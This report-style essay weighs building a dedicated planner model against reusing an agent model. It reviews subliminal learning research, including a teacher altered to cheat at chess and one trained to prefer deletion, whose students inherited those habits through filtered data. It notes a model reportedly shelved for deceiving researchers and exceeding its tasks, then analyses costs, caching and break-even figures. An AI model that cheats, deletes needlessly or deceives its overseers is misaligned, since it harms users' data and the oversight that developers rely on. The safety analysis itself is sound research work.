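How often the student says "cat" depends heavily on the training method. With about 25,800 lists, one student in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gave that answer 87% of the time and another gave it 3% of the time.

A preference for cats is very different from a habit of taking shortcuts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that experiments on such preferences can't show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal.

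In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model's activations so that it cheated against a chess program it couldn't beat honestly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Student models trained on 100,000 lists of numbers the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position in the lists, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

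### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models with the same starting weights, but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this with an argument that can be simplified as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change Δ, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output, on some input, with respect to its weights. The two outputs then differ by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ(JΔ), and the inner product of this direction with Δ is

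Δ · Jᵀ(JΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If JΔ isn't zero, the student moves partly towards that change, even if the text is only numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its derivatives are different.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along that vector to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

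Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a weight matrix W and learning a small correction BA to it. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions it can use. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that each rank needs its own learning rate, which the comparison had not allowed for. Their 87% result came from a rank-1 correction and their 3% result from training all the weights, but penalties on large changes and more distinct examples also strengthened the effect at high ranks. A company that uses LoRA to fine-tune a planner on a very large set of an agent's plans may therefore be especially exposed to the effect.

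The shared starting model was also less essential than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture in small models, and found some transfer in every case. With sampled numbers, transfer was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students were more likely than any control to name the target animal, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

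However, pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities. This is partly because the teacher ranks words related to its favourite animal higher even in unrelated text, so the probabilities reveal the trait fairly directly. In a version of the test using only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, almost none of the trait passed from the 160-million-parameter model to a larger one once Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss.

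### Filtering an agent's plans

Dang, Xie and Younis ran an experiment much like the one a planner's developer would want in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks whose correct answer was to delete something. They then had the fine-tuned model generate 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

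The student models were tested on 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not necessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one test they only wrote a plan, while in another they acted step by step and could investigate first.

| Model | Plans that chose a destructive action first | Executed attempts that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
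| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second row suggests that part of the effect on written plans comes from the style of the training data, since a model trained on short plans learns to commit to an action at once. The deletion habit accounts for much of the rest. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the 35.5% averages three training runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The teacher had also learned its habit by imitation, whereas an agent learns by reward.

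A stricter filter didn't help. A language model checked 1,200 retained plans and removed one, and students trained on the rest averaged 41.8%. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. The original filter may have contributed, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and so changed the mix of tasks, but larger models passed on the habit even when it removed little. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students still obeyed at least 97% of the time in nearly every test.

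With a Qwen model as the student, 25.5% of plans began with a destructive action, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. The increase was smaller than with Llama, and in one of the three runs the rate fell to 3.6%.

Ordinary copying remains a problem whichever student the developer chooses. Suppose 20% of an agent's migration plans contain a shortcut, and reviewers reject 90% of those plans and 5% of the sound ones. The training set then contains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 bad plans for every 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 good ones, so about 2.6% of its plans are bad. These will mostly contain the shortcuts that reviewers find hardest to recognise, such as "use the fast import setting", and the student learns to write them.

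A developer who knows which trait to look for can also counter it directly during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far a student model could move along a direction associated with a trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

### Choosing the student

Differences in the teachers and students may explain why distillation did not transfer Korean in one set of experiments but did transfer a preference for cats in another. Unlearn-and-Distill suppresses the skill before the teacher produces any output, whereas the teacher in the cat experiments had its preference switched on, which affected the numbers it generated. The student in the Korean experiments began with random weights, while the student in the cat experiments was a copy of the teacher's base model. Tang and colleagues found that students taken from the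 first 2,000 steps of pretraining acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, which suggests that a student needs some existing knowledge to pick up such signals.

UNDO falls between these cases. With α = 0.25, as in the weapons test, three quarters of each weight's value comes from the teacher. Hidden traits might therefore pass more easily than they would to a fresh network, though nobody appears to have checked this.

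A checkpoint of the same agent from just before action training is the most convenient model to train as a planner, but probably also the riskiest. It starts without the agent's tendencies, but because the agent was trained from the same weights, training the checkpoint on the agent's plans may pass some of them on. It would be safer to suppress shortcuts in the agent before it writes any plans, and then train a model from another family on the text of those plans rather than on the agent's token probabilities. The developer would still need to test the planner on awkward cases, using the same system prompt as in training, because Nief and colleagues found that a hidden trait often disappears under a different prompt.

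The planning skill entries in this table are inferences, because none of these experiments measured how well a model plans before and after the separation.

| Option | Planning skill kept | Tendencies that may remain | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch from before action training | Loses whatever only acting teaches | Those learned from agents' records in earlier data | A second round of post-training, and part of pretraining if the developer filters out agents' records | Weak, with no direct test on planners |
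| Suppress, then distil into fresh or noised weights | Most of it, if the distillation text includes enough planning | Any that the suppression missed | 60–80% of retraining at UNDO's strongest setting | Good for skills in small models, none for tendencies |
| Subtract or localise the changes | Most of it, except skill stored in the same weights as the habit | Any stored outside the deleted or subtracted part | Low for subtraction; GRAFT needs a monitor from the start of training | Moderate for GRAFT, weak for subtraction in agents |
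| Train on the agent's filtered plans | Only what the written plans show | Shortcuts that reviewers miss, and hidden traits, especially with a shared starting model | Writing and reviewing thousands of plans | One close experiment, with large differences between runs |

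## Why developers reuse the agent model

A developer who makes a separate planner has a second model to train, test and run. The agent model already exists, so using it in planning mode adds little cost beyond that of the tokens it processes. A dedicated planner has to be good enough, or safe enough, to justify the extra expense.

### What a second model costs

Training a small planner can take fairly little compute, as EAGLET's roughly 50 reinforcement learning iterations suggest. But the developer also has to evaluate the planner, which means collecting test requests and having executors or experts try the plans.

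Developing a separate planner also adds safety testing. When OpenAI released a separate coding model in February 2026, it published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on that model's risks and safeguards. Closely related models can share some of this work, but not all of it. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the larger Astra model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and the smaller Sol did not, though both reached the same thresholds for cybersecurity and biology. A planner that only writes text would still need such tests, because a person or another model could use its plan to break into a network.

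A finished model can also turn out to be unfit for release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). If a product needs two models, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing in this way, the product has a 19% chance of a delay (1 − 0.9²).

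The same case offers some support for a dedicated planner. The model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). Action training can teach a model to overstep its task, so a planner without that training might have passed. However, OpenAI's reports don't establish that action training was the cause.

Serving a separate planning model is expensive if few people use it, because its weights take up memory on costly chips even when no requests arrive. Suppose a set of chips costs $40 an hour and can produce 800 plans an hour, or 5 cents per plan. If customers request only 80, each plan costs 50 cents. When the agent model also does the planning, its chips can handle other agent work between plans.

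Each model also needs its own prompts. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in a large experiment in 2026, but Lin explains that the company didn't have time to tune the prompts for such a new model, so it used GPT-5.5.

A dedicated planner starts to fall behind when a new agent model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2 brought the total to eight main versions by 17 November 2026, or one every nine or ten weeks. A developer can retrain the planner for each version or let it lag behind the agent. Retraining should take less work with practice, since the goals and rubrics can be reused, but each new planner will still need testing.

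### OpenAI merges its coding model into the main one

OpenAI used to offer separate Codex models for programming alongside its general ones. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4, a general model that took over the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that the new version number was partly meant to simplify the choice between models in its coding tool, also called Codex. Its published results show how little the merger cost in coding performance:

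| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| GDPval (professional tasks in 44 occupations) | 70.9% | 83.0% |

The specialised model stayed about two points ahead on command-line work. For most customers, that lead would hardly justify a second model that did much worse on professional tasks.

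Later releases continued this pattern. In April, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Romain Huet, who said that "there's no separate coding line anymore" and confirmed that OpenAI would not release GPT-5.5-Codex. OpenAI's *Codex Models* recommended the general GPT-5.5 for most coding tasks, although it still listed GPT-5.3-Codex. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in its coding tool, workplace product and developer service on the same day.

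OpenAI still sells some specialised models. The price list in its *Flagship models*, from shortly before GPT-6.2, includes one for cybersecurity at twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, one for the life sciences at one and a half times, and one for law at the same price. None is a planner, but the list shows that OpenAI will maintain a separate model for a market it considers worthwhile.

The Codex models were agents, so what happened to them is only indirect evidence about planners. A later general model can also learn the skills that made a coding model useful. But a dedicated planner is supposed to be safer because of what it has not learned, so merging it into an agent might preserve its planning skill but would remove that safety advantage.

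### Prompt caching

Switching between a planner and an agent in the middle of a conversation has a cost of its own. A language model remembers nothing between requests, so the harness sends it the whole conversation every time. Prompt caching lets the server avoid processing the same text repeatedly. In the database case it would work like this:

1. Claude Code sends the system prompt, the tool definitions and the company's request. The server processes all of it and stores the intermediate results.
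2. The model asks to see the old database's configuration. Claude Code adds the file to the end of the conversation and sends everything again.
3. The server recognises the beginning, loads the stored results and processes only the new text.
4. This repeats each time the model uses a tool.

The server can reuse stored results only for the beginning of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier one, and it has to process everything after the first difference again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's ordinary plan mode preserves the stored results because it adds its instructions as new messages at the end.

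Another model can't reuse the stored results of processing a conversation, because they depend on the weights that produced them. Even a planner fine-tuned from the same agent would have to process the conversation separately, as Opus and Sonnet do whenever `opusplan` switches between them.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists what each kind of processing costs. For most Claude models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. The discount is larger on the newest ones, at a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. These are the costs for a conversation of 100,000 tokens:

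| Model | Read from the cache | Process afresh | Process afresh and store for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $0.02 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.25 |

Suppose Opus 5.5 has planned the database move and the conversation has reached 100,000 tokens. Processing that history in the next request costs $0.02 if Opus continues but $0.25 if Sonnet takes over, even though Sonnet is the cheaper model. Going back to Opus for a revised plan costs another $0.50.

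Sonnet's lower price can make up for the cost of the first switch. If each request adds 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs about $0.035 with Opus and $0.0175 with Sonnet once the history is cached, so the switch breaks even after about 13 further requests. Carrying out a long plan would easily take that many, but a small repair might not.

Larger cache discounts have made switching models relatively more expensive. Cache reads now cost the same on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so a developer who moves a long conversation from Fable to Opus saves nothing on its history. OpenAI has also increased its cache discount. Cached text cost a tenth of the input price on GPT-6 Astra and costs a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra, or $0.40 per million tokens compared with $8 for uncached input, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

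A dedicated planner can avoid most of this cost if it doesn't need the whole conversation. A 5,000-token brief costs $0.02 at Opus 5.5's normal price, the same as reading 100,000 tokens from its cache, and the plan adds only a little text to the executor's conversation. But whoever writes the brief has to know what matters. If the brief leaves out the Saturday billing job, the planner must rediscover it or plan without it. Subagents have the same problem because they start without the main conversation and sometimes have to reread files, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*.

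Caching also matters less when people review the plans. Stored results expire after a period without requests, by default five minutes for developers who pay by the token and an hour for subscribers within their usage limits. If the operations manager takes two hours to approve the plan, even the original model has to process the conversation again. For a single important migration, saving 23 cents is not a good enough reason to choose a planner. The cost of switching matters more to companies that run thousands of coding sessions a day.

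### Cursor's SQLite experiment

The price of models also gives developers a reason to do the opposite and use separate planners and executors. In 2026 Cursor had groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. As in the company's browser project, planners divided the work among workers. Cursor then graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, from a test suite it had not mentioned to the agents.

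The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total costs. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive coding model.

| Planner | Workers | Cost | Formally graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Yes |
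| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | No |

After four hours, the four graded systems had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all eventually passed every test. Using Composer for the workers cut the cost of the Opus system by 74%. However, Cursor only informally graded the program that Opus built alone and drew no conclusion about its quality, so the two Opus systems may not have done equally good work.

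Price per token explains only part of the differences in cost. The workers in the GPT-5.5 system cost $9,373, about 23 times the $411 they cost in the system that paired Opus with Composer. The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to pricing, but its figures also show that the GPT-5.5 system used 14.7 billion tokens and the other used 2.6 billion. Low costs didn't require two models either, since Grok 4.5 served as both planner and worker for less than the combination of Fable and Composer.

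Lin gives another reason to separate the roles. A planner that never writes code doesn't fill its context with details, so it can keep track of the whole project while each worker focuses on one piece. This supports using separate conversations, which two copies of the same agent can have.

The two mixed systems used a general frontier agent as the planner and the specialised model as the worker. That makes commercial sense because workers processed at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so a cheaper worker saves money on most of them. Planning needs fewer tokens, but Cursor wants the best available judgment for it.

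A dedicated planner could still save money. In the cheapest system, planning with Opus accounted for about $928 of the $1,339. A dedicated planner at half the price would save $464 if it used the same number of tokens. But if its plans were vaguer and the workers needed twice as many tokens to follow them, the extra $411 would reduce the saving to $53. Something like this happened with Fable 5. Its planning cost slightly less than Opus's because it used far fewer tokens, but its workers needed several times as many tokens as Opus's workers and cost more than $1,300.

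### Where a dedicated planner could pay

A dedicated planner is more promising in fields where testing plans is expensive, such as clinical trials. An agent can't practise running trials, so action training gives it less of an advantage there, though it may still have learned useful general habits from other tasks. Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained planner scored well below GPT-5-Thinking, so a developer in such a field would probably need a strong starting model as well as good rubrics.

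A dedicated planner may also make sense for narrow, repeated work. A company that plans 50,000 similar database migrations can spread the cost of training over all of them, and a small planner may be enough because the requests vary so little. The company also has less reason to replace the planner when new general models come out, as long as it already does the job well.

An outside company may have trouble finding a suitable model to train. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and those who still have access can train only the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1. Developers normally keep the checkpoint from before action training to themselves. The company would therefore have to start from a model with public weights, and many of those have already learned from agents.

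A customer might also pay more for the assurance of a planner that has never had action training. The developer would need to prove the model's training history, and the customer would need a reason to value it. The EU's AI Act partly helps with proof. It requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and what a model is designed to optimise for, and to show regulators this documentation on request. A regulator could use it to check whether a planner had been rewarded for its own actions. But the documentation requirement doesn't make it easier to bring a planner without action training to market.

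OpenAI's safety thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so they give dedicated planners little advantage. A planner with as much knowledge of cyberattacks as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably fall into the same category, however its developer had trained it. Developers would have a more direct reason to build dedicated planners if an insurer charged less for them or a hospital required them.

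### A break-even calculation

The choice comes down to whether the harm that a dedicated planner prevents is worth more than its disadvantages. In a simple model, the planner is worth building if

(h_A − h_D) · L > q · V + c + F/N.

Here h_A is the chance that a plan from the agent leads to serious harm, h_D is the same chance for the dedicated planner, and L is the cost of that harm. The term q is how much less likely the planner's plans are to succeed, and V is the value of a success. F is the fixed cost of training, testing and maintaining the planner, spread over N plans, and c is the extra running cost per plan.

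Suppose a successful migration is worth $20,000 and the dedicated planner succeeds one percentage point less often, so q · V is $200. The planner also costs $1 more per plan to run. The developer spends $500,000 to build and test it and replaces it after a year, when it has written 5,000 plans, which adds $100 per plan. The total disadvantage is $301 per plan. If a serious data loss costs $1 million, the planner has to prevent one such loss in about every 3,300 migrations to break even.

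If the agent's plans cause such a loss once in 10,000 migrations, the dedicated planner isn't worthwhile on these figures, even if it eliminates the risk. At one loss in 1,000 migrations, the planner is worthwhile if it prevents about a third of the losses.

The answer depends on how long the planner lasts. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the developer rebuilt the planner that often at the same cost, each version would write only about 1,000 plans, and the fixed cost would rise to $487 per plan. The planner would have to prevent a loss in one of every 1,450 migrations. If the developer kept the old planner, the fixed cost per plan would stay low, but q would probably grow as agents improved.

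The choice of planner also depends on who bears the cost of failures. Customers notice when plans fail and can switch to a competitor, so the developer bears most of the cost of a weaker planner. But the cost of a rare data loss may fall mainly on the company that owned the data. If the developer bears only a tenth of that $1 million, a dedicated planner has to prevent a loss in one of every 330 migrations to make commercial sense. A developer might therefore reuse the agent even when a dedicated planner would be better overall.

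Cheaper precautions can reduce the planner's advantage further. Cursor's agents review one another's work, and the company found that reviewers with different information or underlying models caught different mistakes. Lin considers this a good use of computing power because reviewing takes much less of it than doing the work. If reviewers catch half of all dangerous steps, whichever planner wrote them, the left side of the inequality halves, and the dedicated planner would need to offer twice the reduction in risk to break even.

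Model prices are public, a developer can work out its own fixed costs, and a customer can estimate the value of a migration. The terms q and h_A − h_D are harder to estimate. Nobody has measured either one by comparing an agent with a dedicated planner that had the same base model and a matching amount of training. A developer can therefore predict the cost of a second model fairly confidently but can only guess at the benefit.
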